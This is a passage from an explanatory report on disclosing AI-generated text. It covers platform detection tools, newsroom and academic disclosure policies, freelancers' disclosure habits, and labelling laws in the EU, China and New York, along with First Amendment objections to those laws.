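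Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, says the company doesn't oppose AI assistance and uses AI itself. He objects to readers giving their attention to something without knowing what it is. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, he argues that constant doubt about what is real damages trust in authorship and threatens writers' livelihoods, including those of writers who use AI thoughtfully. This is the lemon-market argument, and it applies to Substack's own income because the company takes a share of writers' subscriptions.

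Many writers disliked the button. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* quotes Mack Collier, who had written without AI for 20 years, thought AI improved his work and refused to apologise for using it. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, feared that a single false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation almost permanently. Sam Illingworth, who had reported the case of Jerry Falade's withdrawn novel, liked the written statement because it starts a conversation between writers and readers. He thought a score starts from suspicion and prevents that conversation.

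Substack's safeguards address some of this. The scores don't affect how the site recommends posts, and writers can report a scan they think is mistaken and have it removed. But a private result can still harm the writer if the reader posts a screenshot. A writer who turns detection off to avoid false accusations may also look as if they have something to hide.

The button may not stay useful either. The researcher Mor Naaman told reporters that detection was a losing battle, because if readers scan posts, writers will scan them first and change whatever is flagged. Substack accepts that the tool can show only whether AI shaped the words, not how much care went into them.

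Readers who never press the button learn nothing, so the system works best for people who are already suspicious. Medium, another blogging platform, instead introduced a financial penalty in May 2024, barring AI-generated stories from its paid programme. The ban applied even if writers disclosed the AI use, so they gained nothing by admitting it.

### Who controls a newspaper byline?

News editors can stop AI text before it reaches readers, and some early newsroom policies barred it instead of requiring labels. In March 2023, the technology magazine *Wired* ruled out publishing text that AI had written or edited, unless the AI text was itself the point of the story. That August, the Associated Press told its journalists that they could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create material for publication, and that they should treat its output as unvetted source material.

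*Wired*'s rule was stricter about wording, since even using AI to shorten a human draft would break it. The Associated Press emphasized fact-checking more, which better matches the main danger Russell and colleagues found in AI-generated articles. Under either policy, a reader who sees no label must trust that the newsroom enforces its own ban. At most of the American newspapers Russell and colleagues checked, readers can't look up the policy.

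It matters who controls the disclosure. Authors on a forum decide what to admit about their own posts, but at a newspaper the employer decides what appears above a story. When the newspaper chain McClatchy wanted reporters' names on articles its AI tool had made from their work, the reporters could do little more than withhold their names. A missing byline may tell readers very little, because editorials and agency reports often appear without a reporter's name too.

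The company's position was partly reasonable. The reporters had done the original work, so readers could have learned from their names where the facts came from. But a byline also suggests that the named person has vouched for this version of the story, and a reporter may never have approved the tool's wording. A notice could instead name the reporter who gathered the facts, state that AI produced the article, and name the editor who checked it. It would probably help the article's search ranking less than a byline would, and search ranking was one of the company's reasons for wanting the bylines.

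### Rules that researchers rarely follow

Academic publishers generally expect authors to disclose AI use in the paper itself. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed guidance from 11 major publishers. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery, allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose it fully, preferably in the acknowledgements. Authors usually don't have to mention AI that only corrected their language. The policies give little guidance on what to write in a disclosure or how much detail to include.

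Few authors disclose AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 articles in medical education journals, of which about 2.5% contained a statement on AI use. In most of these statements, the authors only named the tool and said they took responsibility. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, by contrast, 81% said they had used AI somewhere in their research or writing.

These two figures don't give a compliance rate. Someone who used AI on one project may have published several papers without it, and some of the reported use would be language correction that needs no disclosure. The survey also wasn't limited to medical education. If only one article in ten involved AI use that its authors had to disclose, a disclosure rate of 2.5% would mean that at most a quarter of those authors complied. If half the articles involved such use, at most 5% would have complied. Under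 any plausible assumption, most authors who should have disclosed AI use did not.

SocArXiv, an online archive where social scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, also wants honest disclosure but relies on people to judge submissions. Its director, Cohen, announced its AI policy in March 2026. The archive had turned away most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and give them time to write the policy. The moderators hoped to keep out fraudulent research and reduce AI-generated text without spending too long on each paper. They also wanted to help independent researchers who were trying to meet scholarly standards but needed guidance.

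Unlike the two forums, SocArXiv won't let software make the decision. Cohen writes that its moderators insist on using their own perception and experience, and refuse to enter a technological arms race. They promise to try to be fair, but not to be perfectly consistent. Authors can submit work produced by a language model to aiXiv, another archive, which accepts it.

Human review avoids having a detector repeatedly reject the same innocent writer, but human judges have biases of their own. LessWrong's moderators also relied heavily on judgement under the 2025 guideline, and by their own account they treated new and established users differently. The archive receives many papers from unknown researchers and could easily do the same, although it has promised to handle appeals.

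### Why writers don't disclose

Some writers don't disclose AI use because they expect to lose trust, and experiments suggest they are right. Others think they have already disclosed enough, or that nobody would want to know. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied such misunderstandings among freelancers, whose clients can set their own rules, in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and put similar questions to 145 clients.

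Nearly four in five freelancers used AI in their work. The researchers identified five approaches to disclosure, and the most common was to admit AI use only if the client asked. Many freelancers didn't see this as hiding anything, and one took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Almost two-thirds believed clients could usually recognise AI use just by looking at the work.

Clients were much less sure they could tell, rating their confidence at 3.11 on a five-point scale, and generally wanted freelancers to raise the subject. So when neither side mentioned AI, the freelancer thought the client knew about it and didn't mind, while the client may have thought it hadn't been used.

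Written policies were only of limited help. Hwang and colleagues showed the clients' own policies to 100 more freelancers, who consistently misread how much AI use the policies allowed. Policies that permitted AI for "minor" or "major" tasks caused the most confusion. Both groups counted proofreading as minor. Freelancers also counted drafting an email with AI as minor, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer or an employer. LessWrong's exemption for "light" editing could lead to the same disagreement.

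Freelancers were more willing to volunteer their AI use when a client's policy encouraged AI, but clients were more likely to demand disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned AI. One would expect this mismatch if freelancers fear the consequences of admitting they used AI.

Disclosing AI use only when asked can work between a freelancer and a client, because the client can easily ask. Readers of a published article rarely get the chance to ask, so a writer who follows the same policy with them will hardly ever disclose it.

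Authors may also not know what to disclose. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people came up with ideas and wrote stories alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the model's, most often after mixed work. A researcher who fills in a disclosure statement on submission day may be trying to remember months of such work, so even an honest statement can be wrong.

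Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed an online form, DAISY, to make disclosure easier. Authors answer questions about their AI use at different stages of research and writing, and the form produces a statement from their answers. In a test with 31 academic authors, these statements covered more of what a full disclosure should contain than statements written without the form, and were on average 127 characters (roughly 20 words) longer. Authors preferred to be able to edit the statement the form produced. They felt no less comfortable with these statements than with those they had written without it.

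The test shows that part of the problem is practical, since people disclose more when asked specific questions. But a more complete statement isn't necessarily more accurate, and a form can't help with authors who don't want to disclose. The test's volunteers had agreed to write a statement, which most people who publish articles never do.

### One post under three rules

An invented example shows how far these rules differ. Ines, a nurse, talks into her phone for 15 minutes about why her hospital's new shift system failed. She gives the 2,000-word transcript to a language model and asks for a clear 900-word essay. The argument and all the examples are hers, but the model rewrites nearly every sentence, moves her conclusion to the front and adds an opening paragraph. Ines reads the result twice, corrects a date and deletes a line that falsely says the new system shocked her.

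| Rule | What decides the matter | What Ines must do | What readers see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong, since March 2026 | How heavily the model edited her words | Put the essay in a marked block | A block with the model's name |
| EA Forum, since July 2026 | Pangram's score | Nothing | Probably one of the AI labels |
| Amazon KDP, if the essay is a chapter in her book | Whether she or the model created the text | Declare the opening paragraph, on a strict reading | Nothing |

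LessWrong's moderators exempt transcription followed by light editing, so Ines could have dictated the essay without a problem. They also don't mind a model suggesting a different order. But this model rewrote many sentences in a row and added a paragraph, so the essay needs a block, even though Ines made corrections. She could label it as joint work by a model and a person. She could also ask the moderators to let her publish it without a block because she stands behind every sentence. If it were her first post, they probably wouldn't accept it even in a block.

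On the EA Forum, her way of working matters only through its effect on the wording. Pangram would probably respond to the model's heavy rewriting, but it might give some weight to the structure of what she originally said. She could check the label before publishing and add a note about the dictation. Without that note, her essay could carry the same label as one generated from a single sentence by someone who had never been in a hospital.

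Amazon's rule is the most lenient towards her, because she created the content and the model refined it. Only the new opening paragraph clearly counts as AI-generated. If she had instead asked the model for a draft and rewritten most of it herself, she would have to declare the whole chapter, even though more of the final wording would be hers.

Someone deciding whether to believe the essay would mainly want to know whether Ines worked those shifts and whether she checked what the model wrote about them. None of the three standard procedures includes either question. LessWrong's moderators would consider them only if she wrote to them first, and if they waived the block, readers would see an ordinary post with no mention of AI.

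## When does the law require written text to be labelled?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required some AI text to be labelled since 2 August 2026. It imposes one duty on the companies that supply AI systems and another on the people and organisations that publish the text those systems generate.

### A mark for software and a label for readers

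Article 50(2) applies to *providers*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which put AI systems on the market under their own names. They must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or AI-manipulated. They can mark text with a watermark, which readers can't see.

Article 50(4) applies to *deployers*, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. They must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

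The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets both duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

According to the guidelines, providers don't have to mark text if the AI only corrected its grammar, lightly polished its style, transcribed it or translated it. They do have to mark summaries, as well as rewrites that go beyond minor corrections and change the style, structure and meaning. Ines's dictated essay would probably need a mark, because the model rewrote nearly every sentence and added a paragraph.

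Providers must also give people a way to detect the marks. The Commission thinks detection should be available to anyone who may come across the text, which is much wider access than OpenAI and Anthropic had announced by the autumn. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across different companies' systems, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

The Commission interprets the publisher's duty broadly. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. It informs the public if it communicates facts, knowledge or opinions, so opinion columns count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The duty can apply even when AI manipulated only some parts of the text, as in the Commission's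 example of a lifestyle article about diets and disease.

A site that only hosts other people's writing isn't a deployer, so Substack and Amazon don't have to label what their users publish. At a newspaper, the deployer is the company, not the journalist. Publishers outside the EU can be deployers if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text. Reed Smith notes that posting a deep fake on the open internet may be enough, even if the poster isn't targeting Europe. If the same applies to text, the law covers many of the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues audited.

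The duty to label applies to text published on or after 2 August 2026, even if AI wrote it earlier. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. That delay didn't apply to publishers, so a newspaper using one of those systems still had to label its text from August.

### When an editor's check replaces the label

Publishers can leave out the label on two conditions. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

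Under the European Commission's standard for the review, reviewers need relevant knowledge and have to examine the substance of the text, including at least checking the facts. Editors need the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on what it says. A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval without engaging with the content isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

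Editorial responsibility means final legal responsibility for publication. The Commission says readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

The guidelines don't require the reviewer and the writer to be different people. If a self-employed doctor has a model draft an article about vaccines, checks it thoroughly and takes responsibility for it, the doctor seems to meet both conditions alone.

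### Four publications

In each of these cases, the provider has to mark the text that its system generates. The publisher's duty varies:

| Publication | Does it need a label? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private person's hobby blog about local politics | No | The blogger uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity |
| A news site whose editor checks its AI-written articles | No | The articles have had a proper review, and the publisher takes responsibility |
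| A company's AI-written health page that nobody has reviewed | Yes | It informs the public about health, and the exemption doesn't apply |
| An AI-written fantasy novel | No | It doesn't inform the public on matters of public interest |

The blogger's position would change if the blog earned regular income, for example from paid subscriptions. A large audience doesn't seem to matter, since the Commission excludes even deep fakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. It is less clear how the rule applies to LinkedIn, where AI text is especially common. A consultant who posts there to attract clients is probably acting professionally, even if no single post earns money.

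The news site could lose its exemption by adding an AI summary after the editor approved the article, unless the editor also checked the summary. The company could avoid labelling its health page by having a qualified person review it. Calling the page a product description wouldn't be enough, because the Commission's exclusion for product descriptions doesn't cover health claims.

The rule mostly doesn't cover fiction, so it would do little about the undisclosed AI text that Chakrabarty and colleagues found in self-published novels. It can apply to non-fiction, though. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change doesn't qualify for the editorial exemption if nobody competent has reviewed it.

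### Following the Code of Practice

Publishers that have to label text can follow a Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the AI Act, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. For text, the Code covers how to design and place labels, and what to do when a person has reviewed the text. Signatories can use an EU icon or an equivalent label of their own, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

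Whether or not a publisher signs, readers must be able to see the label by the time they start reading, without using a tool or taking any special action. A label that appears only when they hover over an icon would probably fail this test, as would a line of tiny type at the end, like the one in Vanderbilt's email. But the law requires publishers to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the text, not what it contributed, so readers may still have to guess whether AI wrote an article or reworked one section.

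The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, declared the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Reed Smith notes that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Signing makes enforcement more predictable, because authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may consider this when setting fines. Publishers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information.

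The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for deployers has 192, among them Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several news publishers, mostly Lithuanian and Greek. News publishers may have little reason to sign, since they can rely on the exemption and their existing editorial procedures.

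National authorities enforce the labelling duty, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. The maximum would therefore be €30 million for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion, and €60,000 for a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million.

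### Readers who expected a human author

Suppose a newspaper has AI write a column, has an editor check every fact, and publishes it under a staff columnist's name. Article 50 doesn't require a label, even though the editor's check does nothing to correct readers who assume that the columnist wrote the column.

The exemption protects some of what readers want. Fact-checking addresses the most serious problem in the newspaper audit, false claims in AI-generated articles. Editorial responsibility means someone vouches for the text and can answer questions about it, as testimony requires. But that may be an editor or a publishing company rather than the person in the byline. The columnist also doesn't need to have done any of the thinking, so readers who want to know what the columnist thinks may not find out.

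The exemption also conflicts with YouGov's British poll, in which most people said they wanted disclosure even when a human editor is involved.

A defender of the exemption could reply that checked articles don't need a warning, and that labelling them would reduce trust in accurate reporting. Since labels tend to reduce trust, the exemption also gives publishers a good reason to check AI text. It works well if labels are meant to warn readers about unchecked text, but badly if they are meant to tell readers who wrote the text.

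Readers in the EU therefore can't infer much from a missing label. A person may have written the text, an editor may have checked AI-generated text, the subject may fall outside the rule, or the publisher may be breaking the law. A publisher that advertised an AI-written novel as human-written might also break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics.

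### China, New York and fake reviews

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more text and have no exemption for editorial review. AI services must put visible labels on the text they generate and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Anyone who posts AI-generated text online, including hobby bloggers, must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence.

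All four publications in the table would probably need a label if they appeared on a Chinese platform. But the rule is easy to evade. An AI service may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, though the service must keep a record for at least six months. Copying and pasting text also removes the file's metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own suspicions.

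In the United States, New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports this deadline and describes the act as the most advanced state bill on AI in news. Earlier versions would also have required human oversight of AI systems and safeguards for journalists' sources, but the final bill deals only with labels.

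The New York State Senate bill *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires a conspicuous notice at the top of news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". It covers newsletters and websites as well as newspapers, and makes no exception for unpaid writers. A court could order a publisher to stop breaking the rule and fine it $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

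The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. Text generated entirely by AI can't be copyrighted in the US because it has no human author, but a larger work by a person can still qualify if it includes AI text. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, therefore expects the exemption to cover many stories written with some AI help.

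The EU and New York can give opposite results because the EU's exemption depends on who checked the text, while New York's depends on whether a person created enough of it. If an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article but changes nothing, the EU requires no label, but New York would require one. If a reporter writes half of an article and AI writes the rest, which nobody reviews, the EU requires a label, but New York probably wouldn't. New York's test better suits readers who care about human authorship, but it would probably exempt most of the articles that the newspaper audit classed as mixed, including any whose AI passages nobody had checked.

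The US also has a national rule on consumer reviews. Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission has prohibited businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The ban applies whether a person or AI wrote the review, and it doesn't require a label. A real customer can have a chatbot word an honest review. The rule protects testimony more directly than a label does, because it bans reviews by people who never had the experience described. Habryka had the same worry about invented reactions in LessWrong posts.

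### Can a government make newspapers label AI text?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Calvert thinks courts would apply strict scrutiny to the New York bill, which means the state would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the label and that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. He points to *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. He also thinks the bill is too vague because it doesn't define "substantially", which leaves the state's attorney general to decide how much use of AI requires a label.

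Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a compulsory AI label would force news organisations to take a position in a public controversy. A newspaper would have to disclose its use of AI but not of other technologies. Such a label only states a fact, as its supporters could point out, but it can lower trust even in an accurate story, so publishers have reason not to see it as neutral.

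The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that publishers could be liable for an accurate story because of the tools used to make it. A local station could also break the law unknowingly by running a national story that AI helped write. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the burden would be greatest for the smallest outlets.

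The bill's Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, says in The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) that it would protect public trust in reporting when that trust is at an all-time low. Calvert doubts it would help much, because distrust of journalists is much older than generative AI. Jon Schleuss, who leads the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, argues for the bill on more practical grounds, saying that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can make them follow the ones they have. Hardly any of the articles flagged in the newspaper audit disclosed AI use, which supports his argument.

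The bill may be harder to defend in court because it also aims to preserve "human news work", and protecting jobs is a less obvious reason for a label than preventing deception. Adding the EU's exemption for reviewed text would answer the broadcasters' complaint about accurate stories, but the attorney general would then have to investigate how editors had checked an article. Publishers already fear that the bill would let the state examine their newsrooms.

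Hochul already vetoed one AI notice requirement on free-speech grounds in November 2026. The bill would have made AI platforms warn users that AI output might be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that the bill covered artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact. The FAIR News Act is narrower in that respect, but it regulates the press, which has especially strong constitutional protection.

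### Who has to prove that a person wrote it?

Some legal scholars argue that AI output isn't speech, because no person stands behind the words when the model generates them. If courts agreed, compulsory labels on AI text would be much easier to defend. Branum (2026) replies in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* that such a rule would also burden human writers, because somebody would have to establish which texts humans had written.

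She imagines a state that requires a label on AI-generated election messages but not on identical messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still writing and posting its own messages. A detector might find that a message resembles AI text, and other checks might confirm that a human controls the account, but none of them can show whether the volunteer stood behind that particular message. The outcome then depends on whether the government must prove that nobody adopted the message or the volunteer must prove that somebody did.

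If writers have to prove their authorship, anonymous ones face the greatest risk. A pseudonymous blogger like dynomight might have to reveal their identity to show that a human wrote an essay. Branum also expects platforms to resort to checking that each account belongs to a real person, perhaps through identity documents or eye scans. People would lose privacy, and the problem would remain, because a verified person can still post AI-written text.

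Branum's evidence against detectors is dated. She cites a detector that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 and research on detectors misclassifying non-native writers, while Pangram has since achieved much lower error rates. But her main point doesn't depend on detectors' accuracy, because even a perfect detector couldn't show whether a person had taken responsibility for a text.

Deciding whether an unknown writer is human is easier in a single court case, because investigators can demand chatbot logs and drafts and question the people involved. Branum accepts this and is mainly concerned with sorting millions of posts. She also accepts that a law can require a known chatbot to identify itself, or punish fraud, without settling whether an unknown writer is human.

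Under the New York bill, the attorney general would have to convince a court that a publisher had broken the rule. The bill doesn't specify who would have to prove that an article was eligible for copyright. In the EU, publishers that rely on the editorial exemption should be ready to show that a proper review took place. But the authorities first need a reason to suspect that AI was involved. A watermark could provide one, unless someone has rewritten most of the text. The law doesn't require a watermark if AI only translated the text.
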